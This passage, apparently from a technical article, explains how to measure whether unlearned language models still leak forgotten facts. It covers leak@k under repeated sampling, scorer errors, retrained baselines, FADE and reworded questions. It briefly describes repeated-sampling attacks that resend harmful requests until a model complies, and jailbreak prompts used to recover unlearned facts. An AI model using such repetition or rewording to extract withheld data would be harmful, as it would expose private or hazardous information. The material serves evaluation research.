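In practice, the average leak@k for a whole forget set rises much more slowly than the formula for a single question would predict, because the questions leak at very different rates. In one invented forget set, every question leaks 10% of the time, so the average leak@k is 65% after ten attempts and practically 100% after a hundred. In a second invented set with the same average rate, a tenth of the questions leak 80% of the time, a fifth 9%, and the rest 0.3%.

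| Attempts | Equal rates | Mixed rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 24% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 48% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 97% |

In the second set, the questions that leak most often account for most of the average rate, but each can count as leaked only once. After a few attempts they have all been counted, so any further growth comes from questions that rarely leak.

Schaeffer and colleagues worked out the shape of such curves for pass@k and for attacks that repeat a harmful request until a model complies. They checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. On every single one, the chance that all attempts had failed fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts, but for most models the average over all of them followed a much slower power law. The explanation lies in the rates close to zero. Suppose the density of questions with rate p behaves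 like C × p^(b − 1) near zero, for constants C and b. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the share of questions that have not yet leaked is about

∫ e^(−kp) × C p^(b − 1) dp ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for given b. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, b is 1 and the share is exactly 1/(k + 1). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law. The growth is faster if hardly any questions have rates near zero, and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a condition under which the remaining share shrinks faster than any power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this with one Llama 3 model, which gave in to every harmful request within the permitted attempts.

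Reisizadeh and colleagues use a power law to summarise their measurements. Writing L_k for the average leak@k, they fit

L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁) k^(−γ)

L₁ comes from the data, and γ is fitted by least squares after taking logarithms. A lower γ means slower growth. For NPO on TOFU, γ is 0.223, so halving the share of questions that have not leaked takes about 22 times as many attempts. For a single question that leaks on 1% of attempts, every 69 additional attempts halve the chance of having seen no leak.

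The fit is convenient, but it is a poor basis for predictions beyond the measured range. The combinatorial estimator stops at k = n, so a tester with 200 answers per question needs some model to say anything about a thousand attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several problems with regressions of this type. The estimates for different k come from the same answers, so they are correlated, and their variances differ. A power law may also hold only for large k, in which case a line through the early points will have the wrong slope. They instead assume that the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, estimate both directly from the number of successes on each question, and predict

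L_k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. In their tests on pass@k and repeated attacks, this predicted the results of up to 10,000 attempts per problem much better than regression did, from a total budget of 10,000 samples. They also suggest spending more of the budget on the problems that have had the fewest successes, since these determine the curve at large k. In an unlearning test, those would be the questions that have not leaked yet.

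Neither model allows for questions that can never leak. Both curves eventually reach 1, but a real curve may level off far below it. In the Enron experiment, the top-k cutoff gave roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 targets a probability of exactly zero, so no number of attempts could have raised the extraction rate above 9.04%. A successful unlearning method should produce this kind of plateau, and a fitted power law would hide it.

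### What existing methods leak

To measure the curves, Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated leak@k for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. On TOFU they tested a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters on the 400 questions about 20 of the fictitious authors, scoring with an entailment model. Generating the 80,000 answers took about ten minutes, and scoring them took half an hour. These are the averages at temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff:

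| Method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 0.288 | 0.527 | 0.723 | 0.844 | 0.886 | 0.359 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.473 | 0.653 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.293 |
| NPO with less varied answers | 0.246 | 0.428 | 0.589 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.229 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.386 | 0.558 | 0.692 | 0.745 | 0.223 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.238 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 0.552 | 0.135 |
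| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.133 | 0.288 | 0.480 | 0.602 | 0.141 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.149 | 0.027 |

BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that treats forgetting and retaining as two nested optimisation problems. LoUK is designed to unlearn without retraining all the parameters, and PMC trains the model on its own preferred answers. NPO looks fairly successful at k = 1, where about a fifth of the answers leak. With 128 attempts, an attacker would answer three quarters of the questions correctly. Some of these answers are guesses, since even the retrained model reaches 0.622. PMC leaks far less than the other methods here, but its average score on the retain set fell from 0.369 before unlearning to 0.235.

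The version of NPO with less varied answers had the best ED score in the experiments by Scholten and colleagues, but here it leaks slightly more than plain NPO at every k. The two groups used different models and training settings, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but an answer that hardly varies can still be a leak.

On MUSE-News, with a Llama 2 model and ROUGE-L as the scorer, the curves are steeper. Between k = 1 and k = 128, NPO rises from 0.23 to 0.94, gradient difference from 0.22 to 0.93, and BLUR-NPO from 0.12 to 0.79. The values in between are less reliable. No attempt can add more to leak@k than the one before it, yet the reported score for NPO rises by 0.05 from k = 2 to k = 4 and by 0.17 from k = 4 to k = 8, which is a larger rise per attempt. The estimator cannot produce this pattern from one set of answers, so small differences between methods on this data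 set mean little.

The WMDP results depend on whether the model still gives usable answers. On the biology questions, the chance of a correct choice rises with k for the RMU model, but for the NPO model it stays at 26%, about the level of random guessing, at every k and decoding setting. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model. When they asked for free-form answers, the NPO model produced gibberish, which scored zero for leakage. A flat leak@k curve can therefore come from a broken model, so a tester has to check performance on the retain set and read some of the answers before attributing the curve to forgetting.

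Other researchers have started to use leak@k. In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) train two small models, one with the forget set and one without it, and use the difference between their token scores to steer a larger model away from that material. They then train the larger model to imitate its own steered output. On TOFU, the resulting model's leak@k matches that of a retrained model, which is the goal of unlearning by definition. However, the method requires a small retrained model.

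### How decoding settings change the curve

Reisizadeh and colleagues also varied the temperature and top-p. On TOFU, with top-p at 0.2, leakage stayed almost constant as k grew, even at a temperature of 1. With the temperature at 0.2 and no top-p cutoff, leakage clearly rose with k. On MUSE-News, both settings affected leakage, but top-p had the stronger effect, and the same was true for RMU on WMDP. They conclude that top-p is the main factor in leakage under sampling.

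The door code example suggests why. At a temperature of 0.2 without a cutoff, the probability that the answer starts with "4" falls from 20% to about 0.2%, but 128 attempts still give a 22% chance of a leak. Repetition can make up for a low temperature, but not for a top-p of 0.2, which leaves "Not" as the only possible first token.

This conclusion depends on the values compared. A top-p of 0.2 leaves only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so it comes close to greedy decoding. The experiment doesn't show that changing top-p from 1 to 0.9 matters more than a moderate change in temperature.

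The sampling settings that leak most on the first attempt may not leak most after many. Hayes and colleagues varied the top-k cutoff on the Enron emails and counted the targets with at least a 10% chance of extraction. With one attempt, about 1.5% of the targets met this threshold when sampling from only the two most likely tokens, more than when sampling from the top 40 or 80. As the number of attempts grew, the wider cutoffs overtook the narrow one. A narrow cutoff makes the likely texts more likely but excludes others that a wider cutoff can still produce over many attempts.

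### Whether the best method stays the best

Reisizadeh and colleagues state that the ranking of unlearning methods stays the same in almost all cases as temperature, top-p and k change, and matches the ranking under greedy decoding. If this were always true, a tester who only wanted to choose between methods could keep using the greedy test. Much of their data supports the claim. On TOFU, the six unlearning methods for which they report both numbers rank the same by greedy leakage as by average leakage at temperature 1. In the leak@k table above, gradient difference, PMC and the two versions of NPO also keep their order from k = 1 to k = 128.

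The exception is the comparison between LoUK and BLUR-NPO. At k = 1, LoUK leaks less than half as much, 0.049 against 0.109. At k = 64 the two leak almost equally, and at k = 128 LoUK leaks more, 0.602 against 0.552. This gap of 0.05 is several times the variation that Reisizadeh and colleagues found when they repeated their evaluation on another model, so chance in the sampled answers probably doesn't explain it.

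Such reversals can happen when methods spread leakage differently across the questions. If one method leaves 5% of the questions leaking on every attempt and the rest never leaking, its leak@k is 5% for every k. If another leaves every question with a 1% chance of leaking per attempt, its leak@k rises from 1% at k = 1 to 72% at k = 128. The measured curves suggest a milder version of this contrast. Probably LoUK leaves many questions with low but similar leak rates, while BLUR-NPO leaves fewer questions with higher rates.

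The two summary numbers, L₁ and γ, do not capture the reversal. LoUK has the lower L₁, and its γ of 0.141 is only slightly above BLUR-NPO's 0.135. With these values, the fitted form gives 0.52 for LoUK and 0.54 for BLUR-NPO at k = 128, the opposite of the measured order. According to the fitted curves, LoUK would leak more than BLUR-NPO only after tens of thousands of attempts. LoUK's measured curve steepens as k grows, which a single power law fitted to the early points cannot reproduce.

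Hayes and colleagues also found that switching from greedy decoding to repeated sampling reversed the ranking of two models. With greedy decoding, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model had a higher extraction rate for Enron emails than GPT-Neo, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but with sampling GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every number of attempts they tried.

A comparison of methods therefore needs a value of k that fits the intended use. Hayes and colleagues suggest basing it on the number of queries an attacker can make, which a provider can restrict with a rate limit. If a provider could limit everyone to 16 attempts per question, LoUK would be the better choice on TOFU, with a leak@16 of 0.288 against 0.373. No such limit exists for a model that people can download and run themselves, and LoUK's advantage disappears by 128 attempts.

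## When is a correct answer a leak and when is it a guess?

In the TOFU experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues, even the retrained model reached a leak@128 of 0.622. Some of the answers counted as leaks were guesses, and others may have been wrong answers that the scorer accepted. Both problems matter more with more attempts, because a single false leak among the k answers can decide a question's result.

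### What different scorers accept

The simplest scorer looks for a keyword. This works well for an answer such as 669 or a door code, which people write in few ways. But the scorer counts "It was not 669" as a leak because it ignores the rest of the sentence, and it misses "six hundred and sixty-nine" because the digits don't appear. It can also mistake one name for another that it contains. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which tests whether models repeat a user's false claim, needed a special rule for answers like "Grease 2", which contains "Grease".

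That test also excludes the reasoning that some models write before their final answer, because this reasoning often mentions both the true answer and the false one. Matching keywords in the whole text would have missed about 70% of the cases in which the original model gave in to the user. An unlearning test may need to include the reasoning, because a secret that appears there has leaked if users can read it.

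ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. The recall version divides the length of this sequence by the number of words in the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Her father was a florist in Porto". The wrong answer "Her father was a baker in Porto" shares six of the seven words and scores 0.86, while the correct answer "Florist" scores 0.14.

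Real TOFU answers show the same problem. One model, asked about Carmen Montenegro's genre, replied that she "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy". The correct genre is historical fiction, but the reply scored 0.8 because it repeated the rest of the reference sentence. TOFU's reference answers are full sentences that largely restate the question, and only a few words contain the fact the model should forget. ROUGE-L recall is a sensible choice for MUSE-News, where the reference is just a keyword or two, such as "100 gigabytes", and it gives credit for partly correct answers.

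In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) measured how well ROUGE detects knowledge. They trained 30 models on data that included the facts in a TOFU forget set, sometimes reworded or written as biographies, and 30 on similar data without those facts. When one model is picked at random from each group, the one trained on the facts has the higher ROUGE score 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 metrics in a similar way and reached 97% with its own metric, which examines a model's internal activations instead of its answers.

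Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This score does little better on TOFU. The wrong answer about Montenegro scored 0.826, nearly as high as a correct answer about another author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, which scored 0.868. Two sentences about the same author's genre are similar in meaning even when they name different genres.

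An entailment model scored both of these answers correctly, giving 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Requiring an answer to entail the whole reference would be too strict. For example, one reference describes Ji-Yeon Park's books as leadership titles about personal growth, professional development and organisational effectiveness. An answer that never mentioned organisational effectiveness still scored 1, which was right because it revealed the genre. But an entailment model has no information about which part of the reference is the secret.

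A language model acting as judge can get this information in its instructions. For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the reference answer and the unlearned model's answer, and asked whether the model's answer conveyed the essential information. The resulting leak@k values were close to those from the entailment model. For WMDP, they used a three-level scale because an explanation can be useful without stating the correct option. In one case, an unlearned model picked the wrong option, but its free-form answer named part of the right one.

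A yes/no scorer misses partial disclosures. When the correct name was Moshe Ben-David, the most revealing of 128 answers from the BLUR-NPO model was "Yossi Ben-David", which counted as successful unlearning despite the correct surname. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) uses a judge that labels leaked keywords, leaked meaning and refusal separately, so an answer can count as both a refusal and a leak.

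Judges make mistakes as well. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) split each reference answer into separate facts and had Qwen3.5-27B judge whether a model disclosed each fact fully, partly or not at all. They then compared its verdicts with one person's on 192 TOFU facts. For full leaks, the two agreed 94.7% of the time, and the judge's leak rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, which could be due to chance. For any disclosure, full or partial, agreement fell to 88.6% and the judge's rate was 11.4 points lower, so the judge missed more disclosures than it falsely reported.

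### How scoring errors add up

Two numbers describe a yes/no scorer. The true-positive rate t is the probability that it flags a real leak, and the false-positive rate f is the probability that it flags a clean answer. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses this model for a judge that checks repeated answers for correctness, and it carries over to leaks. If the true leakage rate is p, the scorer reports leaks at the rate

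pt + (1 − p)f

With p = 1%, t = 90% and f = 1%, the reported rate is 1.9%, and slightly more than half of the flagged answers are clean.

Repeated sampling makes false positives a much bigger problem. Suppose a model never leaks, and the scorer wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently of each other. The chance of at least one false leak in 128 answers is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72%. To keep that chance below 5%, the false-positive rate would have to be under 0.04%, or one in 2,500. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would require running the scorer on about 7,500 answers that people had judged free of leaks, and having it flag none of them.

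Errors are rarely independent, though. A model often gives nearly the same answer many times, and a scorer that misreads one copy will probably misread the others. Suppose the average error rate is 1% because the scorer wrongly flags every answer on 1% of the questions and none on the rest. Then 1% of questions show a false leak, however many answers the tester draws. If the scorer instead wrongly flags a tenth of the answers on a tenth of the questions, practically 10% of questions show a false leak after 128 answers each. The same average error rate can therefore produce false leaks on anywhere from 1% to 72% of questions, so a tester needs to know how the errors are spread across them.

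Correlated errors also limit the benefit of judging each answer three times and taking the majority verdict. If errors were independent, this would reduce a false-positive rate of 1% to 0.03%, and the chance of a false leak in 128 answers from 72% to under 4%. But a judge that misclassifies an answer will often do so again, and one that runs at temperature 0 will nearly always repeat its verdict. Having a person read the flagged answers is more reliable, and the work is manageable with a yes/no scorer because one confirmed leak among the k answers is enough to decide the score.

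Leakage figures from different papers are hard to compare, partly because the papers use different scorers. With an entailment scorer, NPO had a leak@128 of 0.745 on TOFU. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) also used a 400-question TOFU forget set and a Llama model with one billion parameters, but with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, its NPO model leaked on only 14.75% of the questions within 100 attempts and 18.75% within 1,000. The two papers also used different unlearned models, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the scorer. A score of 15% isn't necessarily good, either. If a retrained model scored 2% under the same judge, the unlearned model would clearly be leaking, but if the retrained model also scored 15%, the unlearned model might simply be guessing.

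### Subtracting what a retrained model gets right

A retrained model can give correct answers that are quite specific. On MUSE-News, Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 64 answers about the bus route to Hel, and the most revealing one from the retrained model correctly gave the new number as 669. Among 128 answers to another question, the model correctly said that Vodafone wanted to cut 11,000 jobs. The first answer may be a guess, since the question mentions that the old number was 666. The second could come from other news in the training data. Neither can come from the forget set, unless the experimenters made a mistake when separating the data.

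Scoring the retrained model in exactly the same way therefore gives a baseline that includes lucky guesses, knowledge from other sources and scorer errors. Skow and colleagues turn the comparison into a single number, which they call oracle-normalised residual access:

R = (unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained)

R is 1 if unlearning changed nothing and 0 if the unlearned model scores the same as the retrained one. Skow and colleagues calculate it from the probability that each model gives to the reference answer, but the formula also works with leak@k. The table below applies the formula to the TOFU averages that Reisizadeh and colleagues published, a calculation that neither group made.

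| Model | leak@128 | R at k = 1 | R at k = 16 | R at k = 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 0.886 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient difference | 0.835 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| NPO with less varied answers | 0.764 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.745 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Retrained | 0.622 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LoUK | 0.602 | −1.01 | −0.58 | −0.08 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.552 | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
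| PMC | 0.149 | −1.34 | −1.37 | −1.79 |

At 128 attempts, NPO removed 53% of the leakage in excess of the retrained model's, while gradient difference removed only about a fifth. NPO still clearly failed, but by less than its leak@128 suggests.

R is unstable when the gap between the original and the retrained model is small, because it divides by that gap. With enough attempts, both models may answer nearly every question correctly, leaving almost no gap. Skow and colleagues leave out comparisons between languages where the gap in probability is below 0.05. Judging by the variation that Reisizadeh and colleagues found between repeated evaluations, sampling alone could shift R at k = 128 by a few hundredths, so LoUK's −0.08 is not clearly different from zero. Retraining the model with a different random seed would also change its score slightly.

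Subtraction removes scorer errors only if the scorer makes them equally often on both models' answers, which is unlikely if one model writes fluent sentences and the other writes gibberish.

Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a retrained model leaks on 20% of its answers to each of two questions, while an unlearned model leaks on 40% for the first question and never for the second. R is 0, even though the first answer is still exposed and the second is suspiciously absent. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) make this point about accuracy in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. An unlearned model can match the retrained model's average accuracy and still treat individual pieces of data differently, so they compare the two models item by item.

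### What a score below the retrained model means

A negative R means that the unlearned model reveals the correct answer less often than the retrained model, which never saw it. Unlearning is defined as matching the retrained model's behaviour, so the negative scores of BLUR-NPO, LoUK and PMC miss that target, though they may look like a safety margin to someone worried only about disclosure. The unlearned models may have stopped making reasonable guesses, or lost general knowledge that the retrained model uses to make them. PMC's low score on the retain set suggests that lost knowledge accounts for part of its result.

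R can change with the decoding settings. Under greedy decoding, BLUR-NPO leaked on 9.5% of the questions and the retrained model on 8.3%, so R is 0.05, which looks almost perfect. With one sampled answer per question, R is −0.50. Sampling doubled the retrained model's success rate, as it would for a model that spreads its guesses over several plausible answers, but barely changed BLUR-NPO's.

An unlearned model can reveal the correct answer by choosing it too rarely. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question many times, with its four options in random order. If it doesn't know the answer, it should choose each option some of the time. If an unlearned model chooses three of them about equally often and never the fourth, an attacker can infer that the fourth is correct, even though the leakage rate is zero.

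More often, an attacker would learn only that someone removed the data. That can itself be sensitive, because it shows that the data was in the training set and that somebody wanted it gone. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, note that an attacker may be able to identify unlearned data even if no query retrieves it. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found traces of unlearning in models' behaviour and internal representations.

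Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measured how easily someone who sees only a model's answers can detect what was removed. They tested eleven unlearning methods, scoring how abnormal the answers to forget-set questions looked compared with answers to other questions. Gradient difference did worst: an attacker given one answer from each group could tell which was which about 87% of the time. For RMU the figure was 73%. With some methods the forget-set answers looked less abnormal than the others, but an attacker can still identify them by reversing the rule.

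Some unlearned items are much easier to identify than others. Naderloui and colleagues built an attack that distinguishes unlearned data from data the model never saw, and aimed it at especially vulnerable items. Against an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, it identified up to 54% of the targeted text sequences with a false alarm rate of 1%. This is close to a worst case, but an unusual record that someone asks to have deleted may be just as vulnerable.

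### Comparing whole answer distributions

Both too many and too few correct answers can be a problem, so a tester may prefer to compare the full range of answers the unlearned and retrained models could give. TOFU's measure, forget quality, does this in part. For each question, it computes a ratio that compares the probability of a paraphrased correct answer with the probabilities of several altered, incorrect ones. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in both models. The score is the logarithm of the test's p-value, so 0 is the best possible result.

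In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 after gradient ascent on 1% of TOFU, yet the model still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word. The score depended on which wording of the correct answer the test used, and it fell to −31.05 when they replaced the paraphrased answers with the original ones.

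Their alternative, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), needs no reference answer. It draws answers from both models and compares the probabilities that the two models give to each of them. Writing p* for the retrained model's distribution and pᵤ for the unlearned model's, the measure for one question is

FADE = E[ log( p*(y) / pᵤ(y) ) ] for y drawn from p* + E[ log( pᵤ(y) / p*(y) ) ] for y drawn from pᵤ

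The first part is large if the unlearned model no longer gives answers that the retrained model would give. The second is large if the unlearned model gives answers that the retrained model would not. FADE is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

An invented example with three possible answers shows what it adds.

| Answer | Original | Retrained | Unlearned |
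| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong but plausible | 9% | 75% | 5% |
| Refusal | 1% | 5% | 75% |

The unlearned and retrained models have the same leakage rate, so R is 0, which by that measure means perfect unlearning. But the unlearned model refuses where the retrained model would guess. Its FADE is 3.8, compared with 2.5 for the original model, so unlearning has moved it further from the retrained model.

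Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They drew 100 answers per question without a top-p or top-k cutoff, because a cutoff would have given some answers a probability of zero and made the logarithms infinite. Even two retrained models differ somewhat, so they trained three with different random seeds and used the FADE between them as the lowest realistic score. None of the five unlearning methods they tested on TOFU came close to that score, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further from it as unlearning continued.

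One question was what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father did for a living. A retrained model gave "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30% and "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" 15%. The NPO model gave the videographer answer a probability of less than one in ten billion and mostly produced gibberish. The gradient ascent model repeated the word "narratives". Retrained models also differ from each other, and one of the other two gave the videographer answer only about 0.2%, but that difference is far smaller than the gap between retrained and unlearned models.

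The measure also works for image generators, and *TILDE* (2026) uses it on them. When Cho and colleagues tested a method that removes Monet's style, a classifier no longer recognised the style in 99% of the images. But FADE rose from 84 before unlearning to 335 afterwards, whereas it was 0.27 between two retrained models. When asked for a Monet, the retrained models produced images in some other recognisable style, while the unlearned model produced images with hardly any style.

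FADE is a good test of whether unlearning met its formal goal, but a poor measure of exposure. A model that answers every forget-set question with the same refusal, or with gibberish, reveals none of the answers but still gets a very high score, so the score alone doesn't distinguish it from a model that leaks. FADE also penalises harmless changes in wording and requires access to the probabilities of both the unlearned and retrained models. To learn what users could find out, a tester still needs the leakage rate or leak@k, with the retrained model's score for comparison.

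### Testing without a retrained model

Most large models have no retrained version, so R and FADE are unavailable and the tester has to estimate the guessing rate another way.

The cleanest option is to test secrets whose odds of being guessed are known. A model that guesses a three-digit door code uniformly at random has a 12% chance of finding it within 128 attempts. For a random nine-digit number, the chance is about one in eight million, so a single correct answer is strong evidence of a leak. Experimenters can plant such secrets in the training data and then make the model unlearn them, but the results may not carry over to ordinary facts.

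For ordinary facts, the tester can ask about similar ones that the model has never seen, as Hayes and colleagues did with emails. An unlearning test could use newly invented authors with similar biographies. The share of answers about them that are scored as leaks would estimate the combined rate of correct guesses and scorer errors. The comparison is fair only if the new facts are as easy to guess as the old ones. A new author who writes historical fiction is a reasonable control for Carmen Montenegro, but one who writes opera librettos would make guessing look harder than it is.

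Another check is to compare how often the model gives the correct answer with how often it gives plausible wrong ones. If it names the right street in twenty of fifty answers and no other street more than twice, it is probably not guessing. This check works best when nothing outside the forget set favours the correct answer. If the person has a French name and the right street is in Paris, the model would likely favour that street somewhat even if it had never seen the address.

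For news or other dated material, a model whose training ended before the events can substitute for the retrained one. It will usually differ from the unlearned model in size and general ability. If it is weaker, it will guess correctly less often, which makes the unlearned model appear to leak more than it does. None of these substitutes is precise enough to measure a difference as small as the one between LoUK and the retrained model, but they can show whether a leak@128 of 0.745 comes mostly from retained knowledge or mostly from lucky guesses.

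## Does rewording a question bring back forgotten answers?

A leakage rate applies only to one wording of one question. A tester who draws a million answers to "What is the door code?" still doesn't know how the model would respond to "Which digits open the door?" Before unlearning became a large field, Jiang and colleagues argued in 2020 that a single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a language model knows, since a better prompt may bring out facts that the first one missed. In 2023 Patil, Hase and Bansal applied the idea to deletion by asking for deleted facts again with rephrased questions.

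### Why unlearning might depend on the wording

Unlearning methods train on particular strings. The gradient ascent objective, for instance, covers each question only as worded in the forget set, not other questions with the same answer. A model could meet this objective by losing the fact or by responding differently to those exact strings, which may take a much smaller change. Training on the retain set favours the smaller change because it penalises side effects on similar questions about other people.

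Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Erasing Without Remembering* that existing methods typically erase only the exact expressions in the forget set, partly because these methods are also meant to preserve the model's other abilities. They also found that when unlearned models processed a question, their middle layers still contained the target facts.

Two experiments outside ordinary unlearning make this more plausible. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) trained models to reply "forgot" when the prompt told them to forget something. Inside the model, the correct answer was still the leading candidate until the final layer, where "forgot" replaced it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one new fact after another, until it could no longer answer any test question about some of the earlier ones. When the model had learned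 one of these lost facts from a repeated statement, the statement kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Asked about the lost facts, the model mostly gave the newest fact instead. The training was not meant to remove facts, so this result shows only that a model can fail every test question about a fact and still retain a strong trace of it.

### Reworded questions about fictitious authors

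Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, tested several unlearning methods on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The model was trained on TOFU and then unlearned 1% of it, or 40 questions. A GPT model reworded each question once, keeping the same answer but sharing as few words as possible with the original, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the unlearned model's answers matched the reference. The reworded questions were not used for unlearning or for choosing settings.

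Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, ran a similar test on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They counted a response as a leak if it contained the correct answer word for word.

| Method | Before unlearning, original wording | Before unlearning, reworded | After unlearning, original wording | After unlearning, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLUR | 82.5% | 50.0% | 36.0% | 49.0% |
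| PDU | 82.5% | 50.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| SAUL | 82.5% | 50.0% | about 1% | 1.5% |
| Nullify | 97.5% | 47.8% | 25.3% | 21.8% |

BLUR is the nested optimisation approach behind BLUR-NPO. PDU maximises forgetting within a limit on the damage to the retain set. Choi and colleagues propose SAUL, which trains the model to unlearn the forget set only until it reaches a chosen level of forgetting, and otherwise trains it on the retain set. Nullify adds a correction to the model's intermediate values as it processes the question, without changing its parameters.

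BLUR seems to have removed more than half of the leakage when the questions kept their original wording, but with the new wording the model answered 49% correctly, compared with 50% before unlearning. PDU leaked far less than BLUR on the usual test, at 8.3%, but rewording more than quadrupled that figure. Both increases are well above the variation between training runs, which was under five percentage points. However, the 40 questions concern only two authors, and each question was reworded only once. Other rewordings could give quite different results, which is why newer procedures sample many of them.

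Even before unlearning, rewording cut the model's score from 82.5% to 50%, and its score on retain-set questions from 90% to 57%. Its score on general questions about the world, which it could answer from its original training, barely moved, from 80.3% to 79.5%. The model had probably learned about the fictitious authors too narrowly, from one wording of each question, for its knowledge to carry over fully to other wordings.

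Comparing leakage before and after a rewording can therefore mislead. Nullify's leakage fell from 25.3% to 21.8% when the wording changed, but the model before unlearning lost half of its correct answers, so the share of leakage that survived unlearning rose from 26% to 46%. Zhai and colleagues also tested a retrained model, which scored 8.5% on the original questions and 12.8% on the reworded ones. With that baseline subtracted, 19% of the excess leakage remained in the original wording and 26% in the new one. Nullify's effect carries over to new wordings, but less completely than the raw scores imply.

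Real facts, which usually appear in many wordings in a model's training data, may behave differently. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested unlearning on Counterfact, a collection of short factual prompts such as "The capital of France is". At successive stages of unlearning, it plotted how much each model had forgotten against how well it still did on other data. A larger area under this curve means more forgetting for the same damage. With the retain set as the other data, the area was 0.488 for the original prompts and 0.357 for rephrased ones, assuming that both figures come from gradient ascent, which the paper names only for the first. Both areas use the same retain data, so the drop reflects correct answers that returned when the prompt changed. Jailbreak prompts, written to get round the model's unlearning, were less effective than plain rephrasing, with an area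 of 0.417.

### Where rewording makes little difference

SAUL's leakage stayed close to zero in both wordings. General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain this, because SAUL kept 68% of the retain set in the original wording, against 63% for BLUR. When asked to name an author born in Kuwait City, the SAUL model answered fluently but with the wrong name. A simpler method in the same comparison, which keeps separate optimiser records for forgetting and retaining, also leaked on only 0.5% of the reworded questions, but its reply to the Kuwait question repeated the word "experience" over and over. A low score after rewording therefore needs the same check for broken answers as any other low score.

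SAUL does less well on ROUGE-L. Its average score rose from 0.02 to 0.13 when the questions were reworded, with a standard deviation of 0.22 over five runs. Four runs near zero and one at about 0.5 would produce these figures. Since the judge found hardly any leaks, that one run probably repeated much of the reference sentence but left out the fact.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUSE*, report another case of stability, in a model that takes both images and text. They tested it on MLLMU-Bench, a set of questions about fictitious people's profiles. After unlearning, rewording the questions changed the scores as follows.

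| Task | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After unlearning, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification accuracy | 59.2% | 11.2% | 12.0% |
| Written answers (ROUGE-L) | 0.645 | 0.129 | 0.130 |
| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | 54% | 10% | 10% |

Scores on the retain set hardly changed either, so the reworded questions were still answerable. The training procedure may explain this stability. CUSE samples fresh answers from the model throughout unlearning and corrects those, while most methods use one fixed reference answer. When fixed answers replaced the sampled ones, classification accuracy on the forget set stayed at 57%. The link to rewording is only a guess, because Ding and colleagues tested the reworded questions only on the full method. The picture may also matter. If a photograph already identifies the person, rewording the question changes less of the input than it would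 in a text-only test.

Both results come from researchers testing their own methods, and the SAUL comparison includes BLUR and PDU as competing methods. The numbers may still be accurate, but this is a reason to want the tests repeated with the same rewordings by researchers who have no method to promote.

### Which rewordings leave the most access

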